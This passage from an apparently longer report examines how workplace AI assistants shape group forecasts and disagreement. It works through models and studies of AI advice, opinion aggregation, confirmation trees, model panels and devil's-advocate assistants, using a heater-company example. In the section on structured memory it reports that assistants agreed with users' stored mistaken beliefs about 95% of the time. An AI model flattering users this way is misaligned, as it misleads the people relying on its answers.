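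Suppose the two workers are the heater company's regional heads, who each decide how much to change the stock in their region. Each privately knows whether local conditions call for more stock or less. The company's sales forecast determines how large the change should be. A bold head wants a change 1,000 heaters larger than the company wants, and a cautious one wants a change 1,000 smaller. Because they share a warehouse, the heads also want their figures to be close to each other, and each gives this goal a quarter of the total weight when deciding.

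With these weights, each head settles on four-fifths of their own target plus one-fifth of the target the other reports. A head therefore does best when the report brings the colleague's expected figure close to the head's own target. Before any report, that expected figure is zero because the colleague is equally likely to need more or less stock.

Now suppose the forecast calls for a change of 1,300. A cautious head in a region that needs more stock wants to add 300. If the head reports this honestly, the colleague's expected figure moves only to 60. If the head pretends to be bold and claims a target of 2,300, it moves to 460, which is closer to 300, so exaggerating works better. If the forecast calls for a change of 1,100, the cautious head wants to add only 100. An honest report then moves the colleague's figure to 20 and an exaggerated one moves it to 420, so honesty works better.

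The company could instead announce only that the change will be either 1,100 or 1,300, with equal chances. The heads then plan for 1,200, and a cautious head wants to add 200. An honest report moves the colleague to 40, and an exaggerated one moves the colleague to 440. Because 40 is closer to 200, the cautious head tells the truth whichever figure is right. If bold and cautious heads are equally common, the company does slightly better this way, because it gains more from honest reports than it loses from a vaguer forecast.

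Some communication is still possible with fuller disclosure. In this example, both heads still report truthfully whether their region needs more stock or less, since lying about that would push their colleague the wrong way. But once colleagues realize that a cautious head would claim to be bold, they ignore the claim and learn only whether the region needs more or less.

Vagueness helps the company only when coordination matters fairly little. When it matters a lot, Sinchaisri and Wang find that the company should disclose everything and do without honest reports of preferences. Colleagues who know each other's preferences adjust to them, and those preferences differ from what the company wants. The company's best disclosure policy can also leave both workers worse off than if they had talked directly without the forecast.

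This result is theoretical, with no data from real teams, and it assumes that people work out their colleagues' incentives correctly. The basic result also doesn't require an AI, since a human coordinator with the same information could do the same. In the model, workers may share facts they would otherwise have held back if the company releases the project information only after they have reported. A company has less control over this timing when its managers can ask an assistant for the forecast at any moment.

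## How AI advice affects long-run search and learning

Companies make the same kinds of decisions repeatedly, so advice that improves this year's plan can also limit what employees discover by next year. Few experiments on AI advice lasted longer than a day. Most of what we know about the slower effects comes from simulations and mathematical models, the oldest of which long predate AI assistants.

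### Why slow learners help an organization

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) is the classic account of how organizations balance exploration, which means trying new possibilities, with exploitation, which means making better use of what already works. Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to drift towards it and may become very skilled at mediocre methods.

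March simulated an organization of 50 people and a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts. At the start, each person was equally likely to be right, wrong or without an opinion on each fact, and nobody could check a belief against the world. The organization also had a "code", its official beliefs, which began blank. In every round, people adopted the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moved towards the majority view among the people who had more facts right than it did.

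Everyone always ended up with the same beliefs, and some of those were wrong. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code's beliefs slowly. The code could improve only by taking up beliefs that differed from its own, so once everyone agreed with it, its remaining errors were permanent. The results were by far the best when people learned slowly from the code and it learned quickly from them.

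A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners benefited most, so an individual has no obvious reason to learn slowly. Each heater manager similarly had a reason to give the assistant more weight than was good for the group's average.

In another version, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round. The code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because people who all agreed had no way of noticing that the world had changed. When newcomers with random beliefs replaced a tenth of the staff each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already.

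An assistant that answers from company documents could speed up the process that March wanted to keep slow. A new employee who might have spent a year learning the company's view of the heater market can now get it in an afternoon. The comparison is incomplete because assistants also bring in outside knowledge, while March's code contained only what members had believed.

Lazer and Friedman (2007) found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, where simulated agents copied successful neighbours in a network with no central code. Frequent copying made the agents improve faster at first but left them with worse solutions in the long run.

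### A problem with three decisions

Lazer and Friedman used an NK landscape, a kind of artificial problem that biologists developed to study evolution. N is the number of decisions, and K is the number of other decisions that affect how well each one works. With K = 0, people can make each decision separately. As K rises, a change that helps with one combination of other decisions becomes more likely to hurt with another.

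Suppose the heater company has three decisions, each with two options, and each decision affects the other two (N = 3 and K = 2). The profits in this example are invented.

| Heating element | Offer | Guarantee | Profit (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | Sale | One year | 60 |
| Ceramic | Sale | One year | 50 |
| Wire | Rental | One year | 40 |
| Wire | Sale | Five years | 30 |
| Ceramic | Rental | One year | 70 |
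| Ceramic | Sale | Five years | 75 |
| Wire | Rental | Five years | 20 |
| Ceramic | Rental | Five years | 90 |

A team that sells wire heaters with a one-year guarantee earns a profit of 60. This plan is a local optimum, meaning that any single change lowers the profit, so a team that changes one thing at a time will keep it and never find the plan that earns 90.

Now suppose two other teams sell heaters, one making 50 from ceramic heaters with a one-year guarantee and the other making 30 from wire heaters with a five-year guarantee. If both copy the leading team, they each gain immediately, but all three are stuck at 60. If they instead try single changes at random and keep those that raise profit, the ceramic team has a two-thirds chance of reaching 90 and the other team has a one-half chance. At least one of them reaches 90 five times out of six, and the others can then copy it, so copying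 is useful in this example as long as it comes late enough.

### One adviser for a hundred research teams

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, added an AI adviser to this kind of problem. Each of their 100 agents represents a research team in a scientific community. The problem had 20 decisions, and the AI could advise on 10 of them. In drug research, for example, an AI might help choose a data analysis method but not a way to persuade patients to join a trial. Each agent could explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions without help.

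In each round, an agent had a 10% or 20% chance of copying its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either asked the AI or tried changing one decision at random. It accepted a change only if its results improved, but an unsuccessful attempt still used up the round.

The researchers compared three kinds of advice:

- Uniform advice gave everyone the choices of the most successful agent on the ten decisions that the AI covered.
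- Randomized advice did the same with an agent picked at random from the top tenth.
- Personalized advice worked out which single change, among those ten decisions, would most improve the results of the agent that asked.

The heater problem shows how uniform and personalized advice can differ. Suppose the adviser covers the heating element and the guarantee but not the choice between sale and rental. One team rents out wire heaters with a five-year guarantee and makes a profit of 20. The best team so far sells wire heaters with a one-year guarantee and makes 60. With uniform advice, the rental team keeps wire but switches to a one-year guarantee, which raises its profit to 40. With personalized advice, it switches to ceramic, which raises its profit to 90.

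How well uniform advice worked depended on whether the problem split into nearly separate parts, which Fazelpour and colleagues measured by its modularity, q. The problem had two halves, one that the AI covered and one that it did not. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depended on ten decisions, including itself. At q = 0.8, an average of eight of those ten were in the same half as the decision itself. At q = 1, the two halves were independent.

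When q was at least 0.8, uniform advice improved the final results, most reliably at low or moderate rates of use. When q was 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse. The most successful agent's choices suited that agent's other decisions, but the other agents often wasted a round finding out that those choices did not suit theirs.

Uniform advice also reduced diversity by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured diversity by counting the decisions on which each pair of agents differed, then adding up the average over the whole simulation. Nearly every community ended with a single shared solution, with or without AI, so the figure measures how long diversity lasted before that. Diversity fell most when the problem was highly modular, which is also when uniform advice helped most. A loss of diversity therefore does not by itself show that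 advice has harmed a group, since it may only mean that people have stopped pursuing worse solutions.

Uniform advice brought large gains in the first tenth of the rounds, whether agents could explore 5 decisions or 15. Agents that could explore only 5 kept a small part of those gains to the end. For agents that could explore 15, the gains often turned into losses, because their community could have found better solutions by searching longer. A company with capable staff could therefore see its assistant succeed in a pilot and still do worse in the long run.

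### When personalized or randomized advice did better

Personalized advice helped across a much wider range of problems and rates of use, including the entangled problems where uniform advice failed. At low rates of use, it kept diversity at or slightly above the level of a community without AI. Agents with different plans got different suggestions, so they kept searching in different places.

Much of the benefit comes from how well the advice fits the user's other decisions, rather than from making one small change at a time instead of replacing ten choices at once. Fazelpour and colleagues tested this with an adviser that copied all ten choices from an existing agent, as uniform advice did, but picked the agent whose choices would work best for the user. This adviser also did much better than uniform advice.

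Randomized advice did not help with entangled problems. It varied whose choices an agent received, but those choices still came from someone in a different situation. On fully separable problems (q = 1), it did slightly better than personalized advice at every rate of use. A good set of choices works for everyone in such problems, and random selection kept the whole community from adopting the same set too early.

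Fazelpour and colleagues suggest two reasons why personalized advice lost some of its advantage there. It always recommended the best next step, which can lead to the nearest local optimum. It also gave no information about the ten decisions outside its scope, and the agents had less time to explore those. Further simulations gave both explanations some support. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better, and so did communities whose members concentrated their own exploration on decisions the AI did not cover.

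### An adviser that cannot be wrong about the facts

This result is not evidence that an assistant should adapt its answers to each employee's views. The simulated adviser knew the true payoff of every change it considered and had a complete record of what the user was doing. The agents also knew their own results exactly, so they could reject bad advice immediately. Because no agent could come to hold a false belief and no two agents could disagree about the same fact, the simulation does not test fragmentation. Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading it as a general endorsement of personalization.

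This personalization also differs from the sycophantic adaptation that stored notes can cause. The rental team got a different answer because ceramic heaters would be more profitable for it, regardless of the team's opinion of them. In a real company, the assistant would have to infer both the team's situation and the likely profit. Fazelpour and colleagues tested an adviser that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did slightly worse but produced the same overall pattern. However, those mistakes were occasional and users could recognize each one at once, whereas a team that chooses a five-year guarantee may not learn for five years whether it was a good idea.

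Personalization helped less in an earlier version of the simulation, described in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025). In that version, the AI covered four of the 20 decisions and tried every combination of them. Personalized advice gave the best results when agents asked the AI on about a quarter of the occasions when they could have copied a colleague. When they asked it on three-quarters of those occasions, the community settled on a mediocre solution even with personalized advice, and communities in which only half the agents had access to the AI did best. The benefit of personalization under heavy use therefore depends on how researchers build the simulation.

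In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had networks of 16 people solve a complex problem in the laboratory. In densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. The experiment varied only who could communicate with whom and involved no AI, but if the same holds for assistants, a company could gain from sharing facts widely and lose from sharing one interpretation of them.

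Nobody has yet shown how these effects develop in workplaces over months of using an assistant. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) treats the long-run value of preserving independent search as an open question, and argues that a loss of independence does not by itself show that the group is worse off.

### When people average each other's opinions

The simulated research teams were looking for a better plan, but a company also needs accurate beliefs, such as a forecast of demand. Employees often form these beliefs by listening to each other. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when an AI learns from people's opinions and then influences those opinions.

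They started from the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974. Everyone begins with a private estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions around them, usually including their own. The weights stay the same, and under mild conditions everyone eventually agrees.

Suppose six people in sales start with a forecast of 12,000 heaters and three people in production start with 6,000. The average of the nine forecasts is 10,000. People talk mostly to their own department, so when they revise their forecasts, sales staff give eight-ninths of the weight to the sales forecast and the rest to production's, while production staff give two-thirds to their own department's forecast and one-third to that of sales. After one round, sales forecasts 11,333 and production 8,000. After two rounds the figures are 10,963 and 9,111, and in the end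 everybody agrees on 10,500.

Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between the final consensus and the average of the original estimates. In this example, the gap is 500 heaters. It arises because sales staff hear too little from production, so the original sales forecasts have 75% of the influence on the consensus even though sales makes up only two-thirds of the group.

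The learning gap does not measure distance from the truth. If all nine people had started 4,000 too high, the gap would still be 500, and removing it would leave that shared error in place. The AI in this model only combines what people believe, so the model leaves out both the errors and the useful information that an assistant gets from its training.

### How fast updating can make the consensus worse

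The AI's first answer is a weighted average of the original estimates. After that, each new answer is

(1 − v) × its previous answer + v × the weighted average of current opinions,

where v is the updating speed. With v close to 1, the AI almost entirely reflects what people think now. With v close to 0, it changes slowly. People who give the AI a weight of w then form their next opinion from w times its answer plus (1 − w) times the average they get from colleagues.

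In the heater example, suppose the AI counts all nine people equally, so its first answer is 10,000, exactly the right average. Sales staff mostly ignore it and give it a weight of 0.1, while production staff rely on it heavily and give it 0.8. The final consensus depends on how quickly the AI updates:

| Updating speed | Final consensus | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,500 | 500 |
| Slow (v = 0.1) | 10,222 | 222 |
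| Medium (v = 0.5) | 10,500 | 500 |
| Fast (v = 0.9) | 10,581 | 581 |

The fast AI makes the consensus worse, although it treats everyone equally. Production staff used to listen mainly to each other, so their lower forecast persisted for a while. Now they take most of their opinion from an AI whose answer is two-thirds sales opinion, while sales staff give little weight to the part of that answer that comes from production. The AI's first answer of 10,000 is the main thing that counters this effect, because the AI worked it out before anyone had influenced anyone else. A slow AI stays near that figure for a long time, while a fast one soon replaces it with opinions that sales has already shaped.

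The outcome also depends on how much each group relies on the AI. If sales gives it a weight of 0.8 and production gives it 0.1, even the fast version ends at 9,912, only 88 away from the original average. A company rarely knows these weights in advance, so Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether an AI could be designed to work without that information. They looked for a way to divide the AI's attention between groups that would reduce the learning gap for every possible pattern of reliance and across a range of separation between groups.

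They proved that some range of shares passes the test if the AI updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but practically none does if it updates faster. When the AI updates rapidly, its answers follow current opinion so closely that its effect depends on exactly who listens to whom.

This test is demanding, and an AI that fails it may still help most companies. It includes cases in which one group follows the AI almost completely and the other almost ignores it. The proof also covers very separate groups. If one group is twice the size of the other, the range must include networks in which people are more than 40 times as likely to be linked within their group as across groups. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these limits to simplify the proof, so a threshold may also exist for less divided groups, but the theorem does not establish that.

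Slow updating does not correct an AI that starts with the wrong shares. If 90% of its material comes from sales, with the same reliance as in the table, the final consensus is 11,006 with fast updating and 11,234 with slow updating, because the slow AI stays closer to its distorted first answer. Giving extra weight to the smaller group can correct the imbalance but can also overshoot. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the extra weight improves learning at intermediate levels of separation and worsens it when the groups are either well mixed or very separate.

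### Separate sources for separate topics

In the example so far, everyone has useful information about the same topic. Acemoglu and colleagues also considered two topics, each known to only one group. Sales may know what retailers plan to order, and production may know how many heaters the factory can build. What they call a local aggregator learns about one topic, and only from the group that knows it. Everyone can hear its answer, but the informed group relies on it more.

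People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and the model averages that zero in like any other belief. The table shows the share of each department's knowledge that remains in the final consensus, for the same two departments and an updating speed of 0.5. Everyone gives the single AI a weight of 0.5, and the AI again weights all nine people equally. When each topic has its own source, people give a weight of 0.5 to the source on their own topic and 0.2 to the other.

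| Arrangement | What sales knows about orders | What production knows about capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 25% |
| One AI for both topics | 69% | 31% |
| One source per topic | 91% | 70% |

With a single AI, the two percentages always add up to 100. The AI gives each department the same share of attention on every topic, so giving production more attention improves the consensus about capacity and worsens the consensus about orders. Separate sources avoid this tradeoff. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that local aggregators always improve learning compared with having no aggregator, and that replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

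The size of the advantage in this example depends heavily on the zeros. A sales manager who doesn't know how many heaters the factory can build would normally say so, and colleagues would leave that manager out of the average. A single assistant could also identify questions about capacity and look for the factory's own records. In this model, that assistant would count as several local aggregators, even if employees saw only one product.

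### Documents the assistant helped to write

Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI that learns from people's opinions and later from opinions it has influenced. Copilot's base model doesn't learn from its customers in this way, but company documents can have the same effect. For example, a manager might ask the assistant for a market estimate and put it in a memo, which the assistant later finds when a colleague asks the same question.

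Suppose the company has two independent market reports, one forecasting sales of 14,000 heaters and the other 10,000. An assistant that weighs them equally forecasts 12,000. Then three employees use it to summarize the first report, one for a budget, one for a presentation and one for a set of minutes. The assistant now finds four documents that support 14,000 and one that supports 10,000. If it weighs each document equally, its forecast rises to 13,200 without any new evidence. Real assistants select and combine documents in more complicated ways, but they could make the same mistake whenever they treat summaries of one report as separate sources.

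In the model's terms, a department's share of the AI's attention depends partly on how much the department writes. If sales produces most of the presentations, the assistant may reflect that department's views even though nobody decided it should. Updating speed corresponds roughly to how quickly new documents replace older ones in the assistant's answers.

A company should still hesitate before concluding that slower updating is better. People in the model receive all their information at the start, so an AI that ignores recent opinions misses nothing new. At the heater company, the purchasing manager may learn tomorrow that a rival has cancelled its heater, and an assistant that relies on last month's documents will miss it. March's organization lost its knowledge in a changing world for a similar reason. New documents are a danger mainly when they repeat the assistant's earlier answers.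 The model cannot distinguish those from documents that contain new information, because every opinion after the first round is a mixture of old information.

New evidence from outside could also break the loop. The company will eventually count its heater sales, and that count does not depend on anyone's memo. The loop is more dangerous for beliefs that nobody checks, such as why customers prefer a rival's product. March's code learned only from people who knew more than it contained, but a shared folder has no such filter, so a confident summary of a wrong answer can enter it as easily as a supplier's price list.

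### Two reasons to specialize advice

In both models, specialized advice works better than one answer drawn from everyone. In the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, specialization helps because the best next step depends on what a team has already decided. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it helps because knowledge of a topic is concentrated in one group, and a common pool dilutes it.

The two kinds of specialization would look quite different at work. A personal adviser adapts its advice to facts about the user's work that a colleague could check, so it may recommend ceramic heating elements to one team and a longer guarantee to another. A source on factory capacity draws on the people who run the factory, and it gives the sales manager and the finance manager the same number.

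## Ways to deploy assistants without losing useful disagreement

The simplest way to keep people's judgments separate from an assistant's is to ask people for theirs first. In the earlier calculation for the nine managers, the best forecast came from averaging their unaided figures and counting the assistant's figure once. Researchers have compared a similar arrangement with ordinary AI advice for yes-or-no decisions.

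### The assistant as a separate vote

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without advice.

Suppose every person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is right too. The accuracy of the procedure is therefore

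ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

The heater company could use this procedure to decide whether to open a second production line. If managers are right 70% of the time and the assistant 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 78% for a majority vote among three managers. The first manager and the assistant disagree in 38% of cases, so the company needs an average of 1.38 managers per decision. Nine independent managers would be right 90% of the time, but all nine would have to study the question.

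Berger and colleagues had data from ten studies, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. The data included answers with and without AI advice, so the researchers could work out what the tree would have decided. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The two methods differ only when the first person and the AI disagree:

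| Who was right | Share of all cases | Right answer after ordinary advice | Right answer from the second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view mostly kept it, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. A second person with no view to defend sided with the AI much more often when it was right. But in about half the cases where the AI was wrong, this person made the same mistake without having seen its answer.

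### When ordinary advice does better

In the formula, the tree is as accurate as a person who accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, each with probability h. So ordinary advice is more accurate if people are better at telling good advice from bad than a colleague is at answering the question from scratch. In the production-line example, a manager who rejects 80% of wrong advice would have to accept 64% of correct advice to match the tree, but people in the ten datasets accepted 34%.

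Explaining the AI's reasoning did not usually change the result. The tree was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equal in two. It was less accurate in the other three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right about these 87% of the time, but people working alone were right only 51% of the time, little better than chance, so a second person added little.

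The choice of second person matters in other tasks too. When the second person came from the most accurate third of participants, the tree beat ordinary advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. It did 1 to 3.3 points worse than ordinary advice when the second person came from the least accurate third. A company should therefore save its best judge for the disagreements, which arose in 22% to 49% of cases.

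The tree was also less accurate when the AI was wrong, by 12 points compared with ordinary advice and 17 points compared with people without AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses, but someone worried about monoculture would expect these losses. If the assistant and the first manager share an outdated picture of the heater market, their agreement is final and nobody reviews it. The same could happen in every other decision that depends on the market.

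A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the procedure with a majority vote among three people on six datasets, two of which contained geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It also beat majority votes among 15 people, but the machine alone beat the tree in all six datasets.

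A company that knows its assistant is much more accurate than its staff would therefore lose accuracy by involving them. If managers are right 70% of the time, the tree beats the assistant alone only when the assistant is right less than about 84% of the time. A company still has reasons to keep people involved, because somebody has to answer for the decision, and a company entering a new market can't know in advance how accurate its assistant will be.

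The company can also adjust the tree according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the AI gives a probability, someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a yes. If the threshold is so high that the AI never votes yes, a new production line needs approval from two managers, and if it is so low that the AI always votes yes, one manager's approval is enough.

Both papers recombined answers that people had given separately, so they don't show how managers would behave if they knew a colleague might overrule them. They also didn't test assistants with stored memories of their users. If the AI's vote comes from the first manager's own assistant, those memories may lead it to repeat that manager's view, and their agreement would be very little evidence that the view is right. The vote should come from an account without personal memory, and the question should not reveal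 which answer anyone prefers.

### Panels of several models

Another option is to consult several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 online workers each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. One group predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, another whether defendants would reoffend, and a third whether speed daters would want to meet their partner again. For each case, participants gave an answer, read each AI's prediction and reasons, and could then change their answer.

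Three AIs were better than one in two of the tasks, raising accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% for income and the median from 64% to 68% for dating. The number of AIs made no significant difference for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task, but they came close for dating, so the experiment does not prove that five are worse than three.

How the AIs split mattered more than how many there were. In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs contradicted it, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. In the reoffending and dating tasks, a single dissenting AI in a panel of five also made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. But when the panel split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate than before the advice.

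The AIs in this experiment were small prediction programs. Each was right on 35 of the 50 cases, and the researchers chose ones that disagreed on individual cases. Commercial assistants may disagree less, since the models on public leaderboards often chose the same wrong answer. A panel of commercial assistants would then be unanimous more often, including when it was wrong, and unanimity led people in the experiment to abandon correct answers.

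Panels of assistants could also increase fragmentation. If three assistants forecast demand of 8,000, 10,000 and 13,000 heaters, the finance manager could quote the first figure and the sales manager the last. The company could avoid this by averaging the three figures before anyone sees them and counting the average as one forecast.

### What extra models cannot fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) examined mathematically whether several models can make separate errors if they all learn from the same data. They considered a learning program that uses one set of examples to produce k models, each accurate on its own, and analyzed how often all k are wrong about the same case. If each model had its own independent data and a 10% chance of error on that case, three models would all be wrong 0.1% of the time.

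Cohen and colleagues prove that shared data cannot always achieve this. In some problems, reducing the probability of a joint failure to g requires an amount of data proportional to log(1/g), whatever the learning program does.

A sample may contain no examples of a rare group. Suppose one in 1,000 of the heater company's customers is a landlord who buys in bulk. A random sample of 1,000 customer records has a 37% chance of including none of these landlords. In that case, no model that learns from the sample will get any information about them from it, so adding models won't help. A sample of 4,600 records would reduce the risk to 1%, and one of 6,900 would reduce it to 0.1%.

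Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a program processes its examples. Training several models on the same data can help with these errors. Cohen and colleagues show this for programs whose predictions depend little on which sample they receive. More exactly, if such a program makes the same random choices on two different samples, its predictions for a given case differ with probability at most d. Suppose a single run is wrong about the case with probability q, which must be below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √d of possible samples, the probability that k new runs are all wrong is at most

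(2q + √d)^k.

If q = 5% and d = 1%, then for at least nine samples in ten, three runs would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time. But programs this stable require a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues note that dividing the data among the models is usually more efficient, unless the company needs the stability for another reason.

These results concern the training of models that give yes-or-no answers, and the limit applies to the worst case, so they do not show how often three finished assistants will fail together. The distinction between the two sources of error is still useful. Asking an assistant the same question five times can show how much its answer varies by chance. But if the news that a rival has cancelled its heater is missing from the assistant's training text and from every document it can open, repeating the question will not uncover it. The purchasing manager can find out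 by calling a supplier, which costs less than a second assistant.

### An assistant that argues the other side

A group can also ask an AI to play devil's advocate and argue against whichever option seems likely to win. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 groups of two or three people. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with a recommendation from a separate prediction program to consider. Some groups had no devil's advocate, while the others had one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and opposed either the group's majority or the program's recommendation. It either raised three objections at the start or took part throughout.

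After each message, the version that took part throughout checked whether the writer was analysing the case and, if so, whether the writer agreed with the position the assistant had to oppose. It replied only if both were true, with a sentence or two questioning the writer's reasoning.

Of the four versions, only the one that opposed the program's recommendation throughout the discussion clearly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269. Because the interval nearly includes zero and four versions were tested, the gain could well be chance. Opposing the majority had no clear effect. If the result holds, the heater company should ask for arguments against the assistant's figure of 14,000, even if no manager has endorsed it yet.

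The devil's advocate was less useful in the cases where the group most needed it. The researchers had left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the program's training data, and its predictions were correct for only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. None of the devil's advocates reliably stopped groups from following the program's wrong recommendations in these cases. GPT-3.5 had no information about what the training data lacked, and Chiang and colleagues suggest providing it. The heater company would have a similar problem if one model both made the forecast and generated the objections to it, because the objections would be based on the same outdated information about the market.

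Members of the most accurate groups also thought they had done worst. They rated their teammates' comments 3.82 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made people uncomfortable. A company that judged the tool by a staff survey might drop the version that made groups most accurate.

In a newer experiment, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, 2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who disagreed with them. An AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages, which made the atmosphere more flexible and increased satisfaction.

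In another condition, juniors could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, although the method was meant to protect them. The study focused on how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether either method led to better decisions.

Even a successful devil's advocate takes time and attention. One junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said that if the outcome would be the same, it would be better to save the energy and decide without AI. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested could play devil's advocate among other tasks, so we don't know how much its counterarguments contributed to the groups' better choices.

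An assistant playing devil's advocate adds arguments but not a judgment, because it would have argued the opposite just as readily. The heater company shouldn't count it as a tenth forecaster or take its objections as a sign that anyone disagrees. The company would also do better to use one devil's advocate in the shared discussion than to give each manager a private one. With private ones, the managers would arrive having heard nine different sets of objections.

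### Common facts and personal style

None of these methods stops personal memories from changing the facts that colleagues receive. Memory software commonly puts everything it has stored about a user into the prompt as one long list. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sorting the list under headings such as health, employment and finance helps, keeping the memories and models the same.

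The test questions were designed to provoke failures, so the rates are much higher than a user would see from day to day. With the plain list, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life affected an average of 56% of answers across seven models. The best version, which let the software add its own headings, reduced this by 8.8 percentage points. Assistants also became slightly better at using relevant memories. Leaving out every memory that did not closely match the question reduced the unwanted influence to 24%, but the assistants then failed to use relevant memories properly 71% of the time.

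The headings barely reduced sycophancy. When a stored belief could lead the model to agree with the user, it agreed 96.5% of the time with the plain list and about 95% with the headings. This makes sense because a mistaken belief does the most harm when it is relevant to the question. The note that the sales manager believes the heater market is growing belongs under employment, where the assistant will find it when the manager asks for a forecast.

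The company would have to sort memories by the kind of claim they contain. An assistant could remember that the finance manager likes tables and works on margins. Claims about the market would go into a shared file, with a source and a date. The purchasing manager's news about the rival's heater would then reach all nine assistants, while the sales manager's belief in a boom would stay out of the file until there was evidence for it. Nobody has shown that current memory software can reliably sort memories this way.

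Assistants could still give production and marketing different recommendations, as the personalized adviser did for the simulated research teams, as long as they base both on the same sales figures. A company that trains assistants on staff ratings could also pool the ratings from all departments. In simulations of such feedback, pooling kept the models more similar to each other.

When everyone works from the same facts, everyone shares any mistake in them. If someone enters the forecast of 14,000 in the shared file as a fact, all nine assistants will repeat it. Some managers also have good reasons not to share what they know, such as the confidentiality of a margin report. A shared file therefore reduces fragmentation but makes it more important to collect the managers' own forecasts before they read the file.

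### Choosing an assistant's perspective

An assistant's answers also reflect the outlook its developer gave it, which a company can partly change through instructions or further training. Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts* that firms should choose this outlook deliberately. Their paper, a philosophical analysis with no experiment, describes three options.

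A supportive assistant reinforces the company's goals and values. It might help the heater company's production manager plan a faster launch while pointing out the risk of exhausting the staff. It can help colleagues work together, but it can also make the leadership's view seem more reasonable than it is and discourage people who disagree. A company that gives every employee such an assistant is deliberately creating a monoculture.

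An adversarial assistant questions whether a decision serves the company's values. It might ask, for instance, whether a faster launch leaves enough time for safety tests. Employees may find it easier to let the assistant raise an objection than to raise it themselves. Broestl and colleagues worry that people who rely on it to object will lose the confidence and skill to do so in person. Constant criticism can also damage trust between colleagues.

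A diverse assistant presents the views of several interested parties, such as customers, investors and staff. This may help when reasonable people weigh those interests differently, but it slows decisions down. People may also pick the view that suits them. If sales always quotes the customers and finance always quotes the investors, each side gets better arguments for the position it already held.

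Broestl and colleagues suggest supportive assistants for established firms with good ethical oversight and adversarial ones for firms that want change. But the heater company's needs change within a single week, so it could use an adversarial or diverse assistant until the meeting has settled on a figure, then switch to a supportive one. Nobody seems to have tested such a switch, and it would fail if managers forgot which version they were using.

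### A monitoring procedure for the nine managers

The heater company could find out which of these measures it needs by keeping a record of its forecasts. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Before opening the assistant, each manager sends a forecast to a colleague who isn't taking part, along with the fact that influenced it most.
2. The colleague asks the assistant for a forecast several times, from an account without personal memory, and records the average.
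3. The managers consult their own assistants, hold their meeting and send in their final forecasts.
4. Once the company knows its sales, the colleague compares both sets of forecasts with the result.

Suppose the managers' first forecasts average 10,900 heaters, with a standard deviation of 2,000, and their final ones average 12,000, with a standard deviation of 700. The assistant forecast 12,500, and the company sells 10,000. The typical error of a single manager (the square root of the mean squared error) has fallen slightly, from about 2,190 to 2,120, but the error of the average has more than doubled, from 900 to 2,000. The managers now disagree much less, and their average has moved toward the assistant's figure, which suggests that they have adopted its error.

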